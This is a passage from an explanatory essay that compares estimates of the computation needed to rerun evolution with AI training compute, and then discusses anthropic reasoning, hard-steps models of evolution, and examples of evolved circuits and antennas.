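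The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of computing progress at the existing pace would not close the gap. Japan's K computer, the fastest supercomputer of the time, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and they observed that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and reach 10^31 FLOPS. Their conclusion is barely true with the printed low end, but with the corrected one the computer would still be a thousand times too slow.

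### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when AI might have an effect as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing the task with several biological processes. Her highest estimate, called the evolution anchor, is that training would take as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons evolved.

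Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For the animals, she uses nematodes, a group of small worms. There are about 10^21 of them, and she assumes that each performs 10,000 FLOPS, so

10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOPS × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

It is reasonable to base the estimate on nematodes, even for a history that ends in human beings, because nematodes have probably been numerous throughout, whereas the human population was tiny until very recently. Cotra puts a human brain at 10^15 FLOPS, so the seven billion people she counts perform 7 × 10^24 FLOPS, nearly as much as all the nematodes.

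Shulman and Bostrom's figures are computing speeds and Cotra's is a total amount of computation, so they can't be compared directly. Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10^7, gives a total of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Their choice of a one-year run doesn't affect this total, since a slower computer would do the same computation over a longer time.

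The low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is therefore only three times Cotra's figure. Both calculations put life's nervous systems at 10^25 FLOPS, so the difference comes from the lengths of time they assume. They agree this closely partly by luck. *C. elegans*, a well-studied nematode, has 302 neurons, so Cotra in effect counts about a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom but assigns about thirty times as much computation to each. If Shulman and Bostrom had used the very simple neuron model instead of the high-level ones, their total would have been 3,000 times hers.

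### The cost of a world to live in

Both estimates cover only neurons. Sempere objects that what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the animal's surroundings. A program that learns to play Go, for example, has to keep track of the board. Sempere does not know how detailed the simulated surroundings would have to be. For comparison, he estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and he cites a supercomputer of 6 × 10^16 FLOPS that simulates only the atmosphere.

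Neither example would add noticeably to a total of 10^25 FLOPS. Readers of Sempere's post made a similar point by spreading the computation over the Earth's surface. If simulating the environment took as much computation as simulating the neurons, each square metre would get about 2 × 10^10 FLOPS, and each 10-by-10-metre square would get 2 × 10^12, roughly the power of a modest graphics card. Doubling the total computation would therefore be enough to run a detailed game world covering the whole planet.

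The total would be much higher if every worm needed its own finely detailed surroundings. Running a separate Minecraft world for each of 10^21 worms would take 5 × 10^32 FLOPS, raising the total from 10^41 to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Sempere quotes Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post, as saying that an extra 10% is within the model's precision, a factor of ten is a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 is "a disaster".

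Shulman and Bostrom concede that simulating evolution would take a hopeless amount of computation if the simulation had to reproduce physics down to the microscopic level. Robots living in the real world would avoid that computation, but they could not live faster than real time, and some important steps in their evolution might take millions of years. However, Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly, and AI programs already worked in very simple ones, such as the symbolic world of a theorem prover. Recent language models support this view, because they acquired most of their abilities from text, which takes almost no computation to present to them.

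### A ceiling from sunlight

Energy provides a separate check on these totals, because computation uses energy and nearly all of life's energy comes from the Sun. The researcher Ege Erdil estimated an upper limit by converting the energy Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP using Landauer's principle, which gives the theoretical minimum energy for a computation.

No animal is nearly so efficient. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt therefore replaced the theoretical minimum with the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, and then with that of the whole human body. Their ceilings are 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, four to six orders of magnitude below Erdil's. They consider even these generous, because the average animal is probably less efficient than a human. If they are right, Cotra's total is two to five times too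 high.

These ceilings depend heavily on their assumptions, as a rough calculation shows. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 FLOPS, as Cotra supposes, then the sunlight that reaches Earth in 220 years carries enough energy for 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Nervous systems have existed for 600 million years. The lower ceilings therefore require either counting less than a millionth of the sunlight or assuming that the brain does far less computation than Cotra supposes. They also don't address Sempere's objection. Ahuja and Schmidt began their project in 2023 hoping to estimate how much computation the environment would require, but made too little progress and turned to energy instead.

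### What an engineer could save

Shulman and Bostrom expect an engineer selecting for intelligence to waste much less computation than natural selection, which had no such goal. Greater intelligence often comes with higher energy needs or slower growth, so natural selection may work against it even where it is useful. In a very dangerous place, most animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much of evolution is driven by other competition, such as that between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot exploit the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. An engineer could avoid all this, and could also set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests to keep the search from getting stuck at a local optimum.

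Shulman and Bostrom admit that they have no good basis for estimating how far the computation required could be reduced. The reduction "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and the lowest and highest of these figures lead to totals that differ by 20 orders of magnitude.

| Total before savings | After 5 orders | After 10 orders | After 25 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: 10^41 FLOP | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
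| Shulman and Bostrom, high end: 3 × 10^51 FLOP | 3 × 10^46 | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^26 |

The largest saving is not believable when applied to Cotra's total, because it would mean that the K computer could have evolved a human-level mind in one second. It is less absurd when applied to the high-end estimate, but a good part of it would come from using a neuron model that needs less compute rather than from better selection.

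The citrate-using *E. coli* give some idea of how much time better selection can save. Selecting directly for citrate use cut the wait from about 31,000 generations to as few as 12, a reduction of a little over three orders of magnitude. But citrate use needed only a few mutations, and the experimenters knew exactly what to reward. Intelligence presumably needs a very long series of changes, and nobody knows which early ones to reward.

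Cotra's genome anchor can be read as another estimate, though she did not present it as one. It is based on a search for something as compact as the human genome, using gradients to find improvements where evolution relies on random mutation. According to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, her central figure for this search is about 10^33 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. The difference reflects an assumption about the value of gradients, not a measurement, but it suggests that the largest saving may come from replacing evolutionary search with gradient descent rather than improving it.

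Each of these ways to reduce the computation also requires human work, since someone has to design the tests, choose the artificial world and decide which parts of biology to leave out.

### The largest training runs

As of December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, has the highest training compute in Epoch AI's database of AI models. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023.

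These numbers are uncertain because companies often do not publish them. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI sometimes calculates them from a model's design and sometimes estimates them from its hardware or test scores. Depending on the evidence, the true figure may be 3, 10 or 31 times higher or lower. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest, so GPT-6 Astra may not hold the real record. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for another 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

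None of this matters much compared with the gap to the evolution anchor. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is about a hundred trillion times the figure for training GPT-6 Astra. A data centre that could complete that training run in three months would need about 27 trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP, nearly 2,000 times the age of the universe.

The gap is closing much faster than Shulman and Bostrom expected. They projected from the improvement of ordinary computers, about 40% a year, and thought that more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs could add only a few orders of magnitude. Since 2010, developers of notable models have multiplied their training computation by about 4.3 each year, because hardware has improved and companies have bought far more of it. If that continued, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 22 years and the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range in about 39. But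 spending cannot rise fast enough to sustain this growth for long. Cotra assumed that no project would spend more than 1% of the largest national economy on a training run.

Developers produced very capable systems long before anyone had enough computing power to repeat evolution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve problems that had been open for years. Such abilities can therefore be produced with at least 14 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution used.

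That route used gradient descent on a network that people had designed, not an evolutionary search. The comparison therefore supports Turing's expectation that an experimenter can be much faster than natural selection, but it isn't evidence that evolving such a system would take 10^27 FLOP.

The comparison also slightly favors human designers, because the total for evolution includes every animal that failed, while the figure for GPT-6 Astra covers one successful run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs. A fair count would also include experiments from other laboratories and earlier decades. Even if all of these came to a thousand times the largest run, evolution would still have used a hundred billion times as much computation.

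The training data are a more serious omission. GPT-6 Astra learned language, arithmetic and programming from human writing, so it did not have to invent them. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each used a brain of 10^15 FLOPS for an average of thirty years, they performed about 10^35 FLOP in total, a hundred million times as much as the training run. Only a small part of that thinking ended up in text, and nobody knows how much of it a learner would have to repeat without that text. But a search that began with no human culture would have to perform some of that computation, as evolution did.

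### Do biological totals predict engineering costs?

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method, arguing that natural selection and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one used is no guide to how much the other would need. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of how the forecast had fared, compares this change to the invention of aeroplanes, which no amount of effort could have produced in 1900 but which were ordinary engineering by 1920.

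Cotra weighted six anchors, of which evolution was only one. The lifetime anchor counts the computation one human brain does from birth to age 32. The three neural network anchors start from the brain's speed and the amount of data that networks of comparable size need. They differ in how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped, which may be seconds or years.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
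|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short wait | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium wait | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long wait | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The table lends some support to Yudkowsky's objection. The lifetime and evolution anchors are both reasonable estimates of how much computation it took to make a human mind, yet they differ by 13 orders of magnitude, and biology provides no way to choose between them. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only half the weight of the evolution anchor, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

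The anchors assume the methods of 2020, which have since improved. Alexander cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third every year. Over six years that is a factor of roughly 700, so training GPT-6 Astra with the methods of 2020 would have taken something like 7 × 10^29 FLOP. By this estimate, the largest models have passed the lifetime anchor but are still below the other five, and they are about 11 orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor.

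Cotra originally forecast a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to 2040, and Alexander thinks even that now looks late. He attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled annually. She had relied mainly on one paper about image classification programs, and acknowledged that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. She expected the effective computation available for training, which also reflects hardware growth, to rise 3.6-fold a year, but it rose 10.7-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a difference of about 230 times.

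Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. No new approach has replaced the training of large neural networks, and progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But Alexander credits Yudkowsky with correctly arguing that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra predicted, either because existing methods would succeed early or because researchers would find better ones.

The evolution anchor had little to do with whether the forecast succeeded or failed. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel each other out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours or days, barely changes the predicted date. We therefore can't judge from the forecast's record whether 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's figure for the evolution anchor, would be enough to evolve intelligence. Alexander gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is ten thousand times higher.

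Many readers nevertheless treated that number as an upper limit, reasoning that using as much computation as evolution did should produce what evolution produced. But if life on most planets never becomes intelligent, anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate many planets to be confident of success. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this could take many orders of magnitude more computation.

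## Whether human evolution shows that intelligence is easy to find

The best-known evolutionary argument for human-level AI assumes that evolution's success on Earth was not a fluke.

### The argument and its two versions

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), which compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Evolution has likewise produced intelligence in several separate groups of animals, and Moravec thought this should give engineers "great confidence" of doing the same before long.

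Moravec believed that AI mainly lacked computing power. He compared AI to flight, where a plane with a weak engine needs nearly perfect aerodynamics, but "with enough power anything will fly". He estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and that engineers could close the gap in a decade. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) expressed doubt that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times more processing power, but suggested that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. The history of life can't settle this disagreement, because evolution produced both large brains and the wiring that makes them useful.

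The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more formally in 2010, in a version that Shulman and Bostrom quote:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that we can probably produce human-level AI soon. But if "without miracles" also means "without extraordinary luck", even the first premise is open to doubt.

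Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. Both start from the premise that producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning it did not take extraordinary luck. The argument from problem difficulty has the further premise that engineers, by whatever method, won't find such a problem extremely difficult. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, the further premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to match all the selection that led to human intelligence. Unless engineers can make the search far more efficient, this second version is hard to defend, because rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computation.

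The argument from problem difficulty avoids that calculation, but it relies on a belief about engineers that evidence from evolution cannot support. Anyone who expects engineers to solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom ask how we could tell whether human-level intelligence eventually evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. Either way, every civilization that studies its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet. Someone who interviewed only lottery winners would likewise find that every ticket had won, whatever the odds. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds that produced observers can be observed.

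Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

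Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Here the group is everyone God created. After heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one in a hundred is. The probability of heads is therefore

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. So before you see your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number then favors heads by a hundred to one, and the two effects cancel.

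| | Chance of heads under SSA | Chance of heads with SIA added |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you learn it is between 1 and 10 | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Suppose the universe is large enough to contain civilizations whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them live where evolution succeeded, so under SSA our existence doesn't favor either possibility. Under SIA, our existence favors easy intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because there would be that many more planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

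SIA would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it lets people reach an extreme conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of it. SSA is weak in a different way, because its results can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in the story included only people who had found themselves in the first ten rooms, you could learn nothing about the coin from your room number.

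Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, offer a method meant to avoid both problems. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists, which rises with the number of observers, by the probability of being that person among all observers, which falls with it. The number of observers cancels out, leaving only the probability that there are any observers at all:

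1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose life could arise on N planets, and each has a probability q of producing observers. With a million planets, the probability that at least one produces observers is almost 100% if q is one in a thousand, 63% if q is one in a million, and 0.1% if q is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore strong evidence only against values of q well below 1/N. N may be enormous, since nobody knows how far the universe extends beyond what we can see.

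Brewer and colleagues also show that, without the second factor, a person who had spent her whole life in a cell and knew only that she existed could become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. This is a good reason to treat our existence as nearly neutral evidence, and to look for evidence that we could have failed to find.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

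Abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry are evidence of how easily evolution finds them, because humans could have existed without them. Suppose that, before looking, we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it in bats makes the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in other animals if it evolved separately from ours.

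The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus was given a lobster sealed in a fishbowl with a cork. After several failed attempts, it wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled.

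Crows last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec notes that birds do some of their most advanced learning with brain areas that mammals do not have. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and appear comparable to great apes in several abilities.

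These cases make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to flexible learning and tool use. But all these animals inherited their first neurons from the same ancestor, so they don't show how hard it was for neurons to evolve. They may also share less obvious advantages. Eyes evolved separately in many groups, for example, but all of them use opsins, proteins that the groups' common ancestor already had. Crows, elephants and humans may even have benefited from the same accident, if large-brained birds and mammals could flourish only after an asteroid removed most of the dinosaurs, though this objection applies less to octopuses.

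Another difficulty is that the intelligence of a crow or an octopus might not lead to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which can beat any human at chess but is very hard to adapt to other tasks.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought such intelligence was improbable because only one of about 50 billion species had developed it. But the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many animals extinct and occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. The first species to reach human-level intelligence would therefore usually be the only one, even if the last stage of evolving it were easy.

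Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives. They also cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks some precursor in other animals. Still, Neanderthals were so closely related to us that, even if they evolved human-like intelligence separately, this would be weak evidence about how easily a crow-like or elephant-like animal could evolve it. The evidence from other species doesn't settle that question.

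### What the timing of evolution shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter observed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime. Evolution and the burning of stars are separate processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

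Carter suggested that the delay came from a few hard steps. A hard step is a necessary change so improbable that the average wait for it would be longer than the planet stays habitable. If step i has a small, constant rate λᵢ, and each step has to wait for the one before, the chance of completing n of them by time t is roughly

λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ/n!

To consider only planets that succeed, we divide this by the same expression for the whole habitable period T. The rates cancel, leaving (t/T)ⁿ. On average, successful planets complete the last step after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the period, as given in Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

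Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain suitable for complex life for roughly another billion, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through that period.

| Number of hard steps | Average completion, as a share of the habitable period | Chance of completion within the first 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% |
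| 100 | 99% | One in five billion |

Our arrival date is therefore strong evidence against a history with a hundred hard steps. But we can learn almost nothing from it about how hard each step was, because the rates have cancelled. For example, a burglar might have an hour to pick two locks, one after the other, where one takes ten hours on average and the other takes a million years. In the rare cases where the burglar succeeds, each lock takes about 20 minutes on average, so someone who saw only the successes could not tell which lock was harder.

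*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the dates when life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence arose on Earth to estimate the rates of these four transitions. It concludes that the expected waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. However, this result depends heavily on how probable the researchers assumed extremely long waits were at the start, because the dates barely help distinguish between waits that are all much longer than Earth's lifetime.

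Life's early appearance is also only weak evidence that life starts easily. Life arose perhaps 500 million years after Earth formed. Under one of the formulas that Brewer and colleagues review, even the most favorable rate of life arising predicts this date only about 3.3 times as well as an arbitrarily low rate.

### Hard steps or a slow planet?

Mills and colleagues argue that we may not need any hard steps to explain why humans appeared so late. For most of Earth's history there was too little oxygen for humans to breathe, whereas Carter treated the planet as suitable for them from the beginning. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history to date.

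Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out, or the first to succeed may have taken the available resources. They present this as a testable alternative and say they have not disproved the hard-steps model.

The oxygen figures are compatible with one late hard step. If the period suitable for humans began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years, we appeared about 29% of the way through it. Among planets where a single hard step is completed in time, about 29% would complete it at least that early, so the timing of our appearance is not surprising even if the last step was extremely unlikely.

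Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model by adding environmental delays to it. If the delays after earlier steps total Δ, the average date of the last step becomes

(nT + Δ)/(n + 1)

With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and 1.5 billion years of delays, the last hard step would happen on average at 4.3 billion years if there were two such steps, and at 4.65 billion if there were three. Watson therefore estimates two or three hard steps, compared with four when the delays are left out. The likely candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. Watson proposes testing the model by looking for oxygen on planets around other stars. If oxygen made by living things were common, oxygen-producing photosynthesis would not be a hard step.

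An engineer building AI does not need to evolve photosynthesis or complex cells, so even extraordinary luck in those steps would be no obstacle. Luck in the origin of human intelligence would be a much more serious problem. Watson counts that origin as a hard step because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

The short time in which apes became human does not by itself show that the step was easy. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six million years ago, while hard steps tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart. If there were four hard steps and the last has just finished, the chance that any of the others also fell within those six million years is only about 0.4%. This is evidence against two hard steps since the split, but not against one, because the wait for the last step began when the previous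 one was complete, which may have been long before there were apes. The short time since the split would be evidence against even one hard step only if no earlier animal could have taken it. If many kinds of animal had the chance and failed, the wait was long.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, also place a major obstacle late in evolution. They conjecture that the two hardest transitions were the genetic code and symbolic language. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they have to develop together. In a cell, for example, the genes contain the instructions for building the machinery that reads them. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the evolutionary paths through such a transition could be very narrow, but it doesn't measure how often evolution would find them.

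The record therefore moderately supports the view that evolution from the first nervous systems to animals like crows and octopuses was easy. It gives much less support for an easy path from there to human-level intelligence, because a single very improbable step would fit both the timing and the lack of a second human-level species.

### Evidence from AI systems

AI systems built since 2012 provide evidence without the same selection effect, because we would be here to ask the question even if neural networks had failed. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare and no smooth path of small improvements leads to them. Yet gradient descent, starting from random numbers, has repeatedly found networks that can recognize images, write programs and solve research-level mathematics problems, in far fewer than 10^1000 attempts. For these abilities, at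 least, good algorithms can't be as hard to find as they are in that scenario.

The evidence is weaker for the origin of human intelligence, because language models learn from human writing and so did not have to cross the threshold that Prokopenko and colleagues consider so difficult. Their success shows that a fairly general learning method can acquire language and much of human reasoning from examples, but not how likely a population of animals without language is to invent it.

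Engineers' results with neural networks support the two versions of the evolutionary argument unequally. Before anyone had done much to build intelligent machines, the argument from problem difficulty was meant to persuade people that engineers could build them. Those results are now better evidence for that claim than anything in the fossil record. They support the argument from evolutionary algorithms much less, because the networks did not evolve.

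## Circuits, antennas and enzymes made by artificial evolution

One way to judge evolution against human design is to compare their best solutions to the same problems. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a plan to do this for about thirty tasks, from flying to storing energy. The researchers wanted to know, for example, how long engineers take to go from half to twice evolution's performance. They hoped the patterns would carry over to intelligence, but the project has not reported any results.

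Such comparisons would be hard to interpret anyway, because a bird has to grow from an egg, find its own food and breed, while an aeroplane only has to fly. Artificial evolution allows a fairer comparison, since the experimenter chooses the search's goal and can give human designers the same one.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit, testing every candidate on a real chip rather than in simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), the circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

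The chip had 64 × 64 cells, but Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner. Wiring those 100 cells took 1,800 bits, so there were about 10^542 possible circuits. He allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. With a clock the task is easy, because a circuit can count ticks during each wave. Without one, cells that each respond in under five nanoseconds had to distinguish waves lasting 100,000 nanoseconds from waves lasting a million, which many people thought was impossible.

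The search began with 50 random strings of bits. In each generation, Thompson's program copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others from high-scoring parents, often joining parts of two strings and changing an average of 2.7 bits. To score a circuit, it played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output. The score was essentially the difference between the average voltages for the two tones.

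Thompson had to work to find a score that the search could improve gradually. His earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output voltage was high enough to count as a logical 1, failed. He also had to calibrate the new score carefully. Otherwise, circuits that merely passed the input straight to the output would have earned a little credit, and the search would have been stuck at that local optimum.

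The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied the input, and the last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after about 250,000 tests of five seconds each. The run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

Thompson then held the output of each cell constant to see which cells mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse without them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

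No designer would plan a circuit that way, because nobody could solve the equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers instead divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and usually add a clock to keep them in step. These rules make design manageable, but they exclude circuits like Thompson's. The search didn't need them because it only had to measure what each circuit did.

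Evolution also did not select against effects peculiar to that corner of that chip at that temperature. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, centred on about 31°C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. Loading the same bits into a different part of the chip cut the score by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that robustness would be part of the score.

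He thought a human designer would need considerably more silicon for the same task, but conceded that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. Nobody built a rival under the same restrictions, so although the experiment shows that evolution can find a design outside normal engineering practice, it doesn't show that evolution beats engineers. In practice, an engineer would add a clock and get a circuit that works on any chip of that type. Twenty-five years later, Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* found that evolvable hardware had no mainstream use. Engineers do now use the small physical differences between chips, but to give each chip a unique identity.

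### An antenna for three satellites

For NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, an evolved antenna can be compared with a human design. The mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across, with one antenna on the top and another on the bottom. NASA had hired a contractor, who used conventional methods to produce a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound in a spiral. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, a team that included researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, evolved an alternative.

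They represented each candidate antenna as a short set of building instructions. One instruction added a piece of wire of a given length, and three others each rotated the building direction about a different axis. The instructions formed a tree, so the wire could branch. Each set described one arm, which the software copied three times to make a symmetrical four-armed antenna.

A simulator then calculated how strongly the antenna would transmit in each direction, known as its gain, and how well it matched the radio's electronics. The fitness function multiplied three penalties, and the search looked for the lowest result:

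F = mismatch × gain error × number of directions with too little gain

As a design improved, the mismatch penalty fell steeply until the design met the requirement, then more gently, and finally not at all. This stopped the search from perfecting one property that was already good enough at the expense of the others.

While the first evolved antenna was going through its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antennas now also had to transmit straight up, where a symmetrical four-armed antenna sends nothing. The team switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been hard to manufacture precisely. Their new fitness function set a target gain of 2 decibels and a minimum of 0 for most directions. A gain of 1 added one penalty point, but a gain of −1 added five, because each decibel below the minimum counted triple. Since the satellites would spin about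 40 times a minute, the team also replaced the third penalty with one for uneven gain around the antenna.

They had a new prototype within a month. It looked like a bent paper clip, and it flew in March 2006 as the first evolved hardware in space. On a model of the spacecraft, the team compared different pairs of antennas:

| Antennas on the spacecraft | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
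| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five months for the contractor's. It was also simpler, because it did not need the extra circuit that a helix requires to feed its four wires.

This is good evidence that evolutionary search can produce a better design than a professional, with less labour, on a real job. But Linden and colleagues used their experience of wire antennas to choose the type of antenna, the building instructions and the penalties. The contractor had chosen a different type, so part of the advantage may come from the team's choice of a bent wire. The team also didn't report how a simpler automatic search would have done with the same type of antenna. For a later NASA antenna, they combined evolutionary search with hill-climbing, which repeatedly alters a single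 design and keeps the improvements.

Antennas suit this method unusually well. The physics of radio waves is well understood, so a simulator can score a design quickly and accurately, but working backwards from the desired signal to the shape of the wire is hard. In MIT Technology Review's *Unnatural Selection* (2005), Jason Lohn, one of the team, called antenna design "pretty much a dark art". He had not taken a course in electromagnetism since college, but had a computer that could run 1,000 generations an hour.

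The same article describes how David Goldberg, an engineer who helped to popularise evolutionary search, learned where it fails. In the 1980s his programs matched existing software at reducing the power a gas pipeline used, but on larger problems they got stuck or produced absurd designs. He began to avoid problems with a single best answer and look for those with many good ones. General Electric had such a problem in the 1990s with its GE90 jet engine, and used evolutionary methods to remove a whole stage of the compressor.

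### Evolving an enzyme, round by round

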